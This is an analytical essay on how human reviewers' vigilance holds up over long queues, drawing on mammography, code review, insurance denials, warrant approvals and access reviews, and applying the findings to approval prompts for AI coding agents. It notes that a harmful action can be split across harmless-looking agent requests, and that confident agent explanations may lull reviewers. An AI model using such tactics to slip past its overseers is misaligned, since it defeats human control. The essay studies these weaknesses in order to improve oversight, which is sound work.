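| Position in the batch | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

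The threshold more than doubles over 300 readings, while discrimination hardly changes. On these figures, the Norwegian radiologists missed more cancers because they became more reluctant to flag anything. Their median reading time also fell, from 35 seconds at the 10th position to 23 seconds at the 150th, but Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading explains only 17% of the fall in cancers flagged.

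Backmann and colleagues had no information on cancers diagnosed between screenings, though, which is a serious gap because they could count a miss only when the other radiologist had flagged the cancer. The number of known cancers per 1,000 readings fell from 4.6 at the 10th position to 4.1 at the 300th. Fewer women with cancer may have come late in the batches. Both radiologists normally read in the same order, so they may also have missed more of the same cancers, which would never appear in the data. If the true number of cancers stayed at 4.6 per 1,000, the catch rate fell from 87% to 74%, and d′ fell from about 2.75 to 2.5.

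Backmann and colleagues also suspect that staff told radiologists about worrying images, which the radiologists then read first. This would exaggerate the decline. Radiologists flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions of a batch, and 48 per 1,000 when they read a single mammogram on its own. The figures in the table come from a model that leaves out positions 1 to 3, but any tip-offs at positions 4 or 5 would still make the early catch rate look too high.

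Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries raised their thresholds, but that this led to more missed cancers in Norway. If English readers recall women for very slight signs of cancer, they can drop the weakest cases without missing many cancers. This is plausible, but the difference between the countries may be small. Between the 10th and 100th positions, the number of cancers flagged in Norway fell by 5%. The English model implies a fall of about 4% over the same stretch, though only the Norwegian decline was statistically significant.

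A much faster change in American clinics points to another possible cause. AuntMinnie's *Batch reading of DBT exams leads to reader performance boost* describes an analysis by Abbey and colleagues of 121,652 tomosynthesis exams, which use X-rays from several angles to show the breast in thin layers. After adjustment for differences between patients and times of day, false alarms fell from 11.5% at the first exam in a batch to 9.4% after three more. The catch rate rose from 82.6% to 84.2%, which was not a significant difference. Three exams are too few to tire anyone, and Abbey and colleagues think that radiologists' eyes adapt to the look of the images, which would make them better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. An editorial published with their paper suggests that readers may also be adjusting their thresholds. Either kind of warm-up could explain part of the early fall in English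 recalls.

### Breaks, interruptions and the order of cases

Readers can feel tired without reading less accurately. In *Take a break* (Partridge, Taib and colleagues, 2023), 45 British readers examined 40 tomosynthesis cases, 19 of them with cancer, over nearly two hours. Twenty-one took breaks, typically of about eight minutes, and 24 worked straight through. Those without breaks reported more fatigue, and their blinks lasted slightly longer, a common sign of tiredness. Accuracy was about 87% in both groups.

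That result doesn't rule out a benefit from breaks. The median catch rate fell from 100% in the first 20 cases to 90% in the last 20 among readers without breaks, and stayed at 92% among readers with them. The fall wasn't statistically significant, and with roughly ten cancers in each set of 20, it amounts to one more miss per reader. False alarms also became slightly less common in the group without breaks, which is again what a higher threshold would produce. Partridge and colleagues didn't randomize the breaks. Nearly all the readers with breaks worked at the first three hospitals to take part, and those without worked mainly at the other three.

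Interruptions, by contrast, seem to lower discrimination, the ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without. In *Impact of Interruptions During Screening Mammography on Physician Well-Being and Patient Care* (Yoon, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2024), nine radiologists read 150 mammograms, 25 of them with subtle cancers, both with and without interruptions. They recalled 35.4% of cases when interrupted and 31.4% when not, and their accuracy was 69.5% and 73.6%. These averages imply that they caught about 65% of the cancers in both conditions, but that interruptions raised false alarms from about 25% to 30% of the cancer-free cases.

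This evidence is weak because both differences were barely significant. It isn't clear how interruptions did harm. Van Alstin, in *Interruptions during mammogram reading increase inaccuracies, radiologist burnout*, quotes Yoon and colleagues on a trend toward shorter reading times, so the radiologists may have been hurrying to catch up.

*Impact of Immediate Interpretation of Screening Tomosynthesis Mammography on Performance Metrics* (2019) found no significant difference, after adjustment, in the odds of recall or of finding cancer between exams that radiologists read in batches and exams that they read immediately. Most Canadian provinces nevertheless call for uninterrupted batches, according to the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs*, which gives 40 to 100 mammograms as the usual range for one sitting.

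The order of cases may matter a little too. Thirteen Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, in random order and in order of increasing breast density. Dense tissue makes cancers harder to see, so the density order went from easy to hard and kept similar images together. Compared with random order, it raised the probability that a radiologist rated a random cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy case from 92% to 93%, and cut the median reading time from 27.9 to 24.3 seconds. The radiologists also read the mammograms in an order in which an AI system had placed each one after a similar-looking one. That order didn't help, perhaps because it put many of the cancers next to each other, starting with 22 in a row.

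### Applying this to approvals

The mammogram studies are good evidence that a person can make 200 careful decisions in a row without a large loss of discrimination. Based on these studies, the most likely change in a long approval queue is a gradual rise in the reviewer's threshold for stopping a request. A shift as large as the one in the English example would have a modest effect. For a reviewer with d′ = 2, raising c from 0 to 0.18 lowers the catch rate from 84% to 79% and reduces the number of sound requests stopped from 31 to 23.

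Training and feedback may help keep that shift small. English readers are formally trained and accredited, and each must read the mammograms of at least 5,000 women a year, about 50 of whom will have cancer. They take an annual test on cases with known answers, compare their results with those of their peers, and review cancers that appeared between screenings. Software engineers who approve an agent's requests in a queue usually have no such training or feedback.

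Experience seems to affect how radiologists' decisions change during the day. The ASCO Post's *Role of Radiologist Experience and Fatigue Level in Recommending Additional Imaging* describes a study by Bernstein and colleagues in which less experienced radiologists recalled more women as the day went on. Partridge and colleagues report that in the same study, false alarms rose with each hour for radiologists with up to five years of experience after training, but not for the others. A novice approving requests might therefore change more over a long queue than these experts do, and might even become stricter.

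Mammograms are also unusually uniform. Each woman has the same four standard views, and the reader asks the same question about all of them. An agent's queue might contain a request to delete a folder, then one to install a package, then one to upload a file, and the harm in a request may depend on a script that the reviewer has to open separately. The reviewer can't adjust to one kind of request, and has more to skip when trying to save effort.

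A second reader protects women from one person's lapses, but an agent can usually act as soon as one person approves. Mammogram readers also set their own pace. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who controlled when each image appeared. There was little sign of a decline over time when the workload was low or medium, but a decline developed when the workload was high. Reviewers with an agent waiting for their answer, or with 150 requests to clear before a deadline, may be closer to the high-workload condition.

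Finally, comparing early and late cases can't detect habituation that built up over years. Partridge and colleagues' readers had been in their posts for a median of ten years, so any such habituation would already have been present at the first case of the day.

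## Code review and the size of the change

In code review, a programmer reads the changes a colleague wants to make to a program and approves them, asks for corrections or turns them down. The author usually submits the changes as a pull request, which shows every added or removed line, file by file.

Code review resembles judging an agent's requests more closely than mammography does, because the material varies and a harmless-looking line may do damage only in combination with another. A well-known guideline limits each reviewer to 200 to 400 lines at a time and 60 to 90 minutes at a stretch. A company might be tempted to copy this limit when deciding how many requests to put in a batch.

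### The study behind the rule

The limit comes from a study at Cisco that SmartBear, a company that sold code review software, finished in May 2006. Over ten months, 50 developers did 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that the developers used SmartBear's product.

*The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear's AgileConnection summary of the results, recommends limiting changes to 200 lines, with an absolute maximum of 400, because reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded 200. It also recommends that reviewers read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour and stop within an hour.

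The summary derives the one-hour limit from the other two, since reviewing 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes an hour. It then says that performance is generally known to drop after 60 to 90 minutes of concentrated work, and treats the agreement as support for the whole study. But the limit is a calculation, not an observation of what reviewers did in their second hour. The English mammogram readers examined 200 cases in a row, over about three hours, with no significant fall in their catch rate.

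SmartBear published the full results as a book chapter. In *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, Conley quotes the chapter's warning that detection rates "plummet" after 60 to 90 minutes, and its conclusion that the number of defects found per hour was constant across all reviews, regardless of external factors. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if detection plummeted after an hour, longer reviews should have turned up fewer defects per hour. The evidence for a constant rate is also thin, since it is only that 94% of reviews turned up fewer than 20 defects an hour, a range that includes reviews that turned up none.

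### Why defects per line can mislead

The case for the size limit rests on a chart that plots defects found per thousand lines against the number of lines. The number of lines is therefore used to calculate both axes, and nobody knows how many defects each change contained.

The number of defects found per thousand lines doesn't show whether a reviewer catches a smaller share of the defects in a larger change. Suppose a reviewer finds 5 defects in a change of 200 lines and 10 in a change of 1,000, which is 25 and 10 per thousand lines. If the changes contained 6 and 12 defects, the reviewer caught 83% both times. If they contained 6 and 30, the catch rate fell from 83% to 33%.

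Large changes may well have fewer defects per line. Renaming a function can alter hundreds of lines with little risk of error, while a ten-line change often repairs tricky logic.

In about 15% of reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those. After reading a sample, SmartBear concluded that authors had noticed and fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes. It therefore took a low defect density as a sign of clean code when there were notes, but as a sign of poor reviewing when the change was large. Conley suspects that the notes made reviewers less critical. If so, an agent that attaches a confident explanation to each request could have the same effect on the person approving it.

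Small changes also produce high defect densities by chance, because a single defect in 20 lines is 50 per thousand. If reviewers found defects at the study's average rate of 32 per thousand lines in changes of every size, nearly half of all 20-line changes would still exceed 37 per thousand, compared with about one in six 1,000-line changes. Chance therefore exaggerates the contrast between small and large changes, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because Brodzinski, in *We 3.5x’d Our Pull Requests with AI*, quotes the chapter as saying that no review of more than 250 lines exceeded 37 per thousand.

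The chart of defect density against reading speed has a similar problem. Defects per line equal defects per hour divided by lines per hour. A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour finds 50 per thousand lines at 300 lines an hour and 25 per thousand at 600. The reviewer may have missed half the defects by reading faster, or may have read faster because the code had fewer defects.

The defects varied in kind. Conley explains that the study counted any change to the code that wouldn't have happened without the review. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 759 defects from 32 reviews and found that 75% of those discovered had no effect on what the software visibly did. Fixing them made the code easier to understand or modify. Defect density could therefore fall because a reviewer facing 1,000 lines stopped commenting on names and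 layout, even if they still caught every harmful defect.

The sample was also smaller than 2,500. SmartBear didn't fully trust the defects logged in its database, so it took 300 reviews at random and counted defects by reading the discussions. It found none in 61% of them, which leaves about 117 reviews with any defects. Among those, the density ranged from 10 to 130 defects per thousand lines. Even the low end of that range would mean ten defects found in a 1,000-line change, yet SmartBear's *11 Best Practices for Peer Code Review* says that density is "almost zero after 400" lines.

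Small changes may still be easier to review well, but the Cisco data can't show this. The data also don't support a limit of 400 lines over one of 150 or 900.

### Newer figures for the same rule

A much larger dataset seems to confirm the rule. Duerschmid's online textbook chapter *Modern Code Review* cites a study of 212,687 pull requests for the claim that 66% to 75% of all defects are detected in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines.

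That study is *From Assessment to Enhancement of Pull Requests at Scale*, by Mariotto, Adriano and colleagues (2025), and its abstract describes research on a different subject. The researchers used software to score the quality of pull requests on six engineering competencies. They also compared how six language models rewrote pull request descriptions, and asked 38 professionals to rate some of the results. The abstract contains no defect counts or findings about the number of lines.

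The 66% to 75% figure, if correct, is the share of all detected defects that came from pull requests of a certain size, not a catch rate. It therefore depends on how much code those pull requests contained. If 70% of the code arrived in changes of 200 to 400 lines, about 70% of the detected defects should come from those changes, even if reviewers were equally good at every size.

Graphite's *The ideal PR is 50 lines long* recommends even smaller changes, based on data from users of Graphite's software. Its measures include review comments per line, which has the same flaw as defects per line, and how often teams later revert a change, which is at least an outcome. Reverts became more common for changes of fewer than 25 lines, possibly because many were hurried fixes.

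### The same defect in the first or last file

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown defects by planting known ones. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues did this in *First Come First Served* (2022) to test whether reviewers pay less attention to files further down the list.

Researchers first looked at 219,476 pull requests from 138 projects on GitHub, which lists files alphabetically. Later files received fewer comments, even after adjusting for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test. The correlation between position and comments was modest, at −0.20. Comments are also a poor measure of missed defects, since a file with nothing wrong in it may receive none.

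In the experiment, 106 people reviewed a change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long. One file had a "corner case" defect: its documentation promised a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. Another file lacked a "break" statement, so the program charged British customers the wrong shipping cost. Fregnan and colleagues randomly assigned which of these two files each person saw first and which they saw last. They didn't tell participants there were defects to find.

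| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last | Odds when last, relative to first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0.36 |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.69 |

The odds of finding the corner case defect were 64% lower when its file came last. The difference for the missing break was not statistically significant, but the uncertainty around it is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for the corner case. The two effects also don't differ significantly from each other, so the results don't justify Fregnan and colleagues' conclusion that position affected only the corner case defect.

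Across all defects, participants found 57% of those in the first file and 40% of those in the last. Of the 50 people who found exactly one defect, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. A split that uneven would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The same files appeared in both positions, so the code can't explain the difference.

This is better evidence of a decline with position than anything in the Cisco study, and the whole change was only about 250 lines long, well within SmartBear's limit. Reviewers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. They may have read the last file less thoroughly because they wanted to finish, and the decline doesn't look much like exhaustion. Most of them didn't think position had made a difference (73% for the corner case defect and 76% for the missing break).

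The experiment counted the defects reviewers caught, so it can't show whether they became worse at telling defects from sound code or less willing to object. It also excluded people who made no remarks and spent under ten minutes on the review, who may have been the most like careless approvers.

Outside experiments, a file's position in the list only roughly predicts when a reviewer reads it. Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers started with the first file in just over half of reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next file in the list.

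### File position in project records

In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for consequences of file position in 330,343 multi-file pull requests from 182 open-source projects. If the next change to a file was part of a bug fix, they counted the file as having had a "latent bug" that the earlier review had missed.

By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had latent bugs, compared with 61.5% of files in 30th position. That is a small difference over a long list, and position may not have caused it. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a 30th file, so the comparison mixes the effect of position with that of size. The files were also in alphabetical rather than random order, which puts particular kinds of file near the end.

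The measure is also crude. Rahman and colleagues identified bug fixes by words such as "fix", "error" and "fail" in the descriptions of changes. They checked that this recognizes fixes well, but a fix to a file may have nothing to do with the lines in the previous pull request. The bug could be five years old or have come from a change to another file. Well over half of all files were counted as buggy, so much of what the measure picks up is probably ordinary maintenance.

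Rahman and colleagues found latent bugs in more than 60% of the files in pull requests of two or three files, 35% in those with ten files, and more than 59% in those with more than 20. They suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones overload them. It is hard to believe that reviewing is so much better at ten files than at three, and a large group of unusual ten-file changes seems a likelier explanation. Either way, these results don't support the idea that smaller pull requests are always safer.

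They also found that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds of any one file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. Ten additional files would lower the odds by about 60%, so a file with a 20% chance of a comment in a five-file change would have about a 9% chance in a 15-file change. Reviewers' limited time could explain this, but so could large changes being full of trivial edits.

### Time, difficulty and position

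The best evidence that size itself lowers the catch rate comes from Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli's *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. They planted defects in one small change and two larger ones, and had 50 people, 46 of them professional developers, review all three. Reviewers found a significantly larger share of the defects in the small change. But the larger changes were also more complex, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number of lines caused the difference.

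A larger change can lower the catch rate in at least three ways. Reviewers reach more of the code late in the review, they may have less time for each line, and the parts of the change may be harder to understand together.

Limited time alone could produce the pattern in SmartBear's chart, even with a reviewer who never tires and gives every line equal attention. In a simple model, this reviewer always has 30 minutes, all code contains 30 defects per thousand lines, and the chance of catching a defect is 1 − e^(−m/10), where m is the number of minutes spent per 100 lines.

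| Lines in the change | Minutes per 100 lines | Catch rate | Defects found per 1,000 lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 15 | 78% | 23 |
| 400 | 7.5 | 53% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 26% | 8 |

If the reviewer had 150 minutes for the largest change, the catch rate would return to 78%. Splitting it into five changes of 200 lines would achieve the same only if the reviewer spent 30 minutes on each. If the reviewer still had 30 minutes in total, splitting would not affect the catch rate.

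It isn't known how much extra time reviewers spend reading large changes. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) found correlations of only 0.11 to 0.32 between the size of a change and how long it took to be accepted, across 401,790 reviews in eight projects. But most of that time could be waiting, since a reviewer may leave a change for two days and then read it in ten minutes.

Time may also explain much of the position effect in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues. Under a formula of the same shape, a reviewer who finds 57% of defects in 8.6 minutes would find about 45% in 6.1 minutes. The actual figure for the last file was 40%. The calculation is rough, because a file can be on the screen without being read, but it suggests that reviewers did worse on the last file more because they rushed it than because they had become less able to judge it.

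The difficulty of a review can grow much faster than the number of files, because some defects are visible only to someone who combines information from several places. For example, one file might pass a price in dollars to another that expects cents. Five files form 10 pairs that could conflict, 10 files form 45, and 30 files form 435. The files in most pairs are unrelated, but the reviewer has to work out which ones are related.

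Baum and colleagues found that people with more working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, were better at finding these scattered defects. Working memory made almost no difference for other kinds of defects. They also tested whether putting related parts of a change next to each other helps. The results trended in that direction but were not statistically significant, and the experiment had fewer participants than planned.

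Splitting a change may make scattered defects harder to find, since parts of the same defect can end up in separate reviews. A problem can also be split across an agent's requests. Copying a file of passwords into a temporary folder might look harmless at request 12, and so might uploading that folder at request 60, but together they could expose the passwords.

Whether smaller batches of requests help depends on how review time is set. If a manager sets aside half an hour for each batch, a reviewer has 9 seconds per request in a batch of 200 and 36 seconds in a batch of 50, so smaller batches should help a lot. If the reviewer spends 30 seconds on each request regardless of batch size, splitting 200 requests into four batches can help only if a new batch restores their attention or makes them less inclined to rush the last request so they can go home.

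### Pull requests written by AI

AI coding agents can increase the number, size and difficulty of changes at once. Brodzinski reports that one team produced 3.5 times as many pull requests after adopting AI, and that the share of large ones rose from 13% to 33%. If both figures cover the same period, the number of large pull requests rose almost ninefold. If the team had spent the same total time reviewing, each pull request would have received, on average, 29% as much time as before.

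The title of Brodzinski's article says that the team now catches fewer bugs, but his argument about larger pull requests relies on common sense and the Cisco chart. It therefore isn't independent evidence that reviewers miss more when changes are large.

Duerschmid cites a 2025 study in which Watanabe and colleagues examined 567 pull requests that Anthropic's Claude Code wrote for open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, nearly 55% without further modification. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether anyone read the pull requests closely, and the same is true of approval prompts for an agent's individual commands.

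In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) similarly suspected that merges and rejections don't reliably reflect an agent's ability unless one also looks at what happened during the review. They collected 11,048 closed pull requests from agents, narrowed these to 9,799 that people had reviewed, and inspected 717 by hand.

There may also be more for reviewers to find. Duerschmid cites research by He and colleagues (2025), who found that warnings from automated code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41% in projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. Both increases persisted. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so current rates may be quite different. Fewer defects wouldn't necessarily make reviewing easier, since people tend to miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare.

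Some companies have responded by having AI do part of the reviewing. Duerschmid reports that an AI reviewer at the software company Atlassian cut the time from opening a pull request to completing it by 30.8% and the workload of human reviewers by 35.6%. These figures don't measure whether the remaining human review became less careful.

None of these studies measures both how long people spend reading an agent's code and what share of its defects they miss. Duerschmid warns of a "rubber stamp" effect, in which reviewers see that a huge change has passed its automated tests and approve it without reading it. The results on file position and time give some reason to expect this effect. To measure it, researchers could plant defects in agent-written changes of different sizes, as Baum and colleagues did with changes to an open-source program, and vary the time available separately from the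 number of lines.

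## Requests signed off in bulk by organisations

Insurers, courts and large companies have people sign off requests that a computer or another person has prepared. This work resembles approving an agent's requests more than a parole hearing does, because the reviewer works from a written file and can often approve it with a click. Some of these organisations log how long each decision takes, which helps show how much the reviewer could have read.

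### Insurance denials at Cigna

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, uses a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to check claims for tests and treatments that typically cost a few hundred dollars. The system compares each claim with a list of the procedures Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. If the procedure isn't listed for the patient's diagnosis, the system flags the claim for denial and a company doctor signs the decision. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

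Former employees of the insurer Cigna told ProPublica, an investigative news organization, that the company's doctors signed claim denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Internal documents reviewed by ProPublica show that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 of them.

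Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews the flagged claims. Cigna also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. It did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

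If the former employees are right, a doctor who signs 50 denials together makes one decision, so decision quality cannot decline between the first denial and the fiftieth. Even at the start, the doctor has almost no basis for telling a wrong denial from a right one without the patient's file, so the accuracy of the denials depends on the list.

Nobody has published the share of denials that were wrong. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer found that the test was necessary, and Cigna paid. Appeals are a poor guide to the overall error rate, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, and those who do may have unusually strong cases.

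Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but allowed them to amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He let some patients pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties to them and engaged in unfair competition. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that these claims survived because Cigna's own rules require a doctor to evaluate the need for care. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. The two sides were still gathering evidence on August 24, 2026, when they asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether the doctors'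 reviews were adequate.

### What review time can show

The time a reviewer spends on a request limits how much of it they can read. For a batch, the limit is simple to calculate:

share of requests properly reviewed ≤ average time per request / time a proper review takes

Cigna's 300,000 denials took about 100 hours, at 1.2 seconds each. If a proper review takes five minutes, the doctors had time to review 1,200 claims properly, or one in 250. Someone who clears 200 agent requests in 20 minutes has time to spend 30 seconds on at most 40 of them.

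The time a request stays open is only an upper limit on the time spent scrutinising it, because the reviewer can leave it open while answering the phone. Reviewers can also spend time on a request without thinking about it. An identity-management specialist at an insurance company said that the company had required managers to write a note for each permission they reviewed, and one manager filled every note with question marks.

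Review time doesn't measure accuracy. When harmful requests are rare, a reviewer who approves everything unread makes mostly correct decisions, and a slow reviewer may not understand what they are reading.

### Search warrants in Utah

American police officers who want a search warrant must usually set out their evidence in an affidavit, a written statement under oath. A judge then decides whether there is probable cause for the search. Utah's electronic system records when the judge opens each application and when they decide, so researchers can see how long each review took.

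*Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analyzed 33,465 warrant applications that more than 3,200 officers submitted between March 2017 and January 2020. Nearly 120 judges and magistrates reviewed the applications and approved over 93% on the first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within 60 seconds.

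The high approval rate could reflect well-prepared applications. Officers know what judges look for, and some ask a prosecutor to check the application first. The legal standard is also fairly low, since an officer only needs a reasonable basis for believing that the search will find evidence of a crime. Judges do send some applications back, so approval isn't purely automatic. They didn't approve roughly seven in 100 at first, and about five of those seven succeeded later.

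In some districts, one judge was 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve a warrant than a colleague, or took seven times as long to review one. Good preparation doesn't easily explain these differences. If the judges saw similar applications, they must have applied different standards or differed in how carefully they read. But officers may take weaker applications to judges they expect to be lenient, and approval rates alone aren't enough to determine which judge was right.

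Review times are more informative when compared with the length of the affidavits. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or only partly read at least half of the warrants they approved. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) describes a judge who spent 26 seconds on a nine-page affidavit before approving the search of a massage parlor. At 300 words a page and a typical reading speed of 250 words a minute, reading nine pages would take about 11 minutes.

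Court officials told the newspaper that there could be innocent explanations. The judge might have read and rejected an earlier version, or an officer might have submitted several affidavits containing the same facts. In either case, the judge would have done some of the reading before the recorded time began, so the upper limit wouldn't apply. De Figueiredo and colleagues took account of resubmissions, repeated text and simpler types of warrant, such as those for drunk driving, and reached the same conclusion. The Utah Judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the study contained some inaccuracies.

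Skimming may be good enough for standard passages that a judge has seen hundreds of times. To look for mistakes, de Figueiredo and colleagues read a random sample of affidavits. They found approved warrants that were unconstitutionally vague, relied on uncorroborated evidence, or contained important errors the judge hadn't caught. This shows that judges miss some bad applications, but not what share they miss.

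Long queues can't explain most of the fast approvals. Judges received 33,465 applications over almost three years, an average of about eight per judge each month. Some judges handle far more than others, and a judge on duty may get several in one night, but few can have reviewed a hundred warrants in one sitting. The software doesn't seem to explain the speed either. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which Van Duizend and others observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median time of two minutes and 12 seconds.

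More reading time would not have exposed every bad application. Before police killed Breonna Taylor in her Louisville home in 2020, a judge had reportedly approved the search warrant and four others within 12 minutes. According to De Figueiredo and colleagues, investigations later showed that the officers who submitted the application had lied under oath. A judge who reads every word of an affidavit can still miss a false statement unless they check it against another source. An engineer who relies on an agent's own description of a command has the same problem.

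### Access reviews

Many companies regularly ask managers to go through lists of the systems and files employees can use, and to revoke any permission an employee doesn't need. Financial and health regulations often require these access reviews. In these reviews, the catch rate is the share of unnecessary permissions that the manager revokes, and a false alarm is when the manager revokes a permission that an employee needs.

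In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether the design of the list affects these decisions. They gave 102 students a one-page description of a fictional marketing department and a list of 160 permissions, half of them unnecessary. They randomly assigned each student a list with every item preset to "keep", every item preset to "revoke", or nothing selected.

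The study's main measure, balanced accuracy, makes the students look better than they were. It also counts 232 permissions that the fictional employees never had and the students never saw. A student who kept everything would therefore score 87.2%, while the actual average was 91.2%. The catch rate and false alarm rate follow from this score and the number of permissions revoked. (If a student wrongly keeps M permissions and wrongly revokes F, balanced accuracy is 1 − F/160 − M/624, and the number revoked is 80 − M + F.)

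| Answer already selected | Average time | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26 minutes | 75% | 10% | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Keep | 19 minutes | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Revoke | 21 minutes | 80% | 16% | 1.8 | 0.1 |

Students with "revoke" preselected caught more unnecessary permissions but also revoked more necessary ones, so the design mainly made them stricter. The number of revocations differed significantly between the three groups, but balanced accuracy did not. With 34 students in each group, the experiment had only a 60% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

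Baumer and colleagues also found no significant correlation between students' time and accuracy, though some students took breaks, so the recorded times are less reliable. Six students finished within six minutes, spending at most 2.25 seconds per permission, and their balanced accuracy averaged 77.1%. That is below the score for keeping every permission, though one careless participant could account for much of the gap. Very short times are a reason to suspect careless work, but above some minimum, time was a poor guide to accuracy. Students' ratings of their own performance were more informative, with a 0.61 correlation with accuracy.

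An older experiment also suggests that time and accuracy can change separately. *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, 2014) compared a new review screen with two commercial systems, using 340 participants. (Jaferian's thesis gives 430 for what appears to be the same study.) The new screen made people more efficient in five of seven tasks but improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another.

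Reviewers in a real company revoked far less than the students did. Groll (2025), a doctoral dissertation, includes a study of a quarterly access review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make, or about 84 each. They kept 93.9% of the permissions, revoked 1.2% and left the rest undecided.

Most of the permissions may have been necessary, especially since the company had done such reviews before. Ten specialists whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed estimated, on average, that 22.8% of permissions in medium and large organizations are unnecessary. If the same share was unnecessary at this company, the reviewers caught at most 6% of the unnecessary permissions they decided on. If only 5% were unnecessary, they caught at most 26%. The students caught 76% overall, but they had a document that settled every case, and half the permissions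 on their list were unnecessary.

These totals can't show whether the company's reviewers did worse toward the end of their lists. Suppose each reviewer caught 76% of unnecessary permissions until they stopped looking, then kept every remaining permission. An overall catch rate of 6% would mean they stopped after about six of their 84 items, and a rate of 26% would mean about 29. But skimming the whole list could produce the same totals. Baumer and colleagues didn't analyze their results by position either, but they published all 16,320 decisions, so other researchers could do that analysis if the records preserve the order.

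To find specific mistakes, Groll and his co-authors trained a model on each reviewer's past decisions, then had the other reviewers' models vote on whether each permission should stay, giving more weight to models trained on similar cases. In one large application, the software flagged 33 of the 34,744 permissions that reviewers had kept, and company experts confirmed that 30 were mistakes. The researchers had deliberately set the software to flag only a few cases, so the total number of mistakes could be much higher. Nexis, which sells software for access reviews, employed some of the researchers in both this study and the experiment with students, so neither is fully independent.

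Some of the confirmed mistakes seem to have come from haste or a wrong click, but others came from a lack of information. In one case, a system administrator kept four permissions belonging to two employees who had left the company the month before. Their manager knew they had left and had marked all their other permissions for removal. Even spending ten minutes on each permission might not have prevented the administrator's mistake.

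## Approval prompts from AI coding agents

A coding agent usually runs on a developer's own computer and can use the developer's files and passwords. When the agent tries to do something that its settings don't already allow, the software pauses and shows a permission prompt. The prompt shows the command the agent would run or the file it would change, and the developer approves or rejects it. Developers see these prompts one at a time, often while doing something else.

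AI coding agents differ in when they ask for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them. By default, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask before changing a project file, while Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor don't. Commands are harder to sort into safe and unsafe, because the text of a command doesn't always reveal its effect. A prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that script.

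A session can easily produce dozens of prompts. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, containing 2 million agent actions. That is about 110 actions per session, roughly 50 of them commands. The number that trigger a prompt depends on the settings, but Anthropic estimates that developers are prompted to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day.

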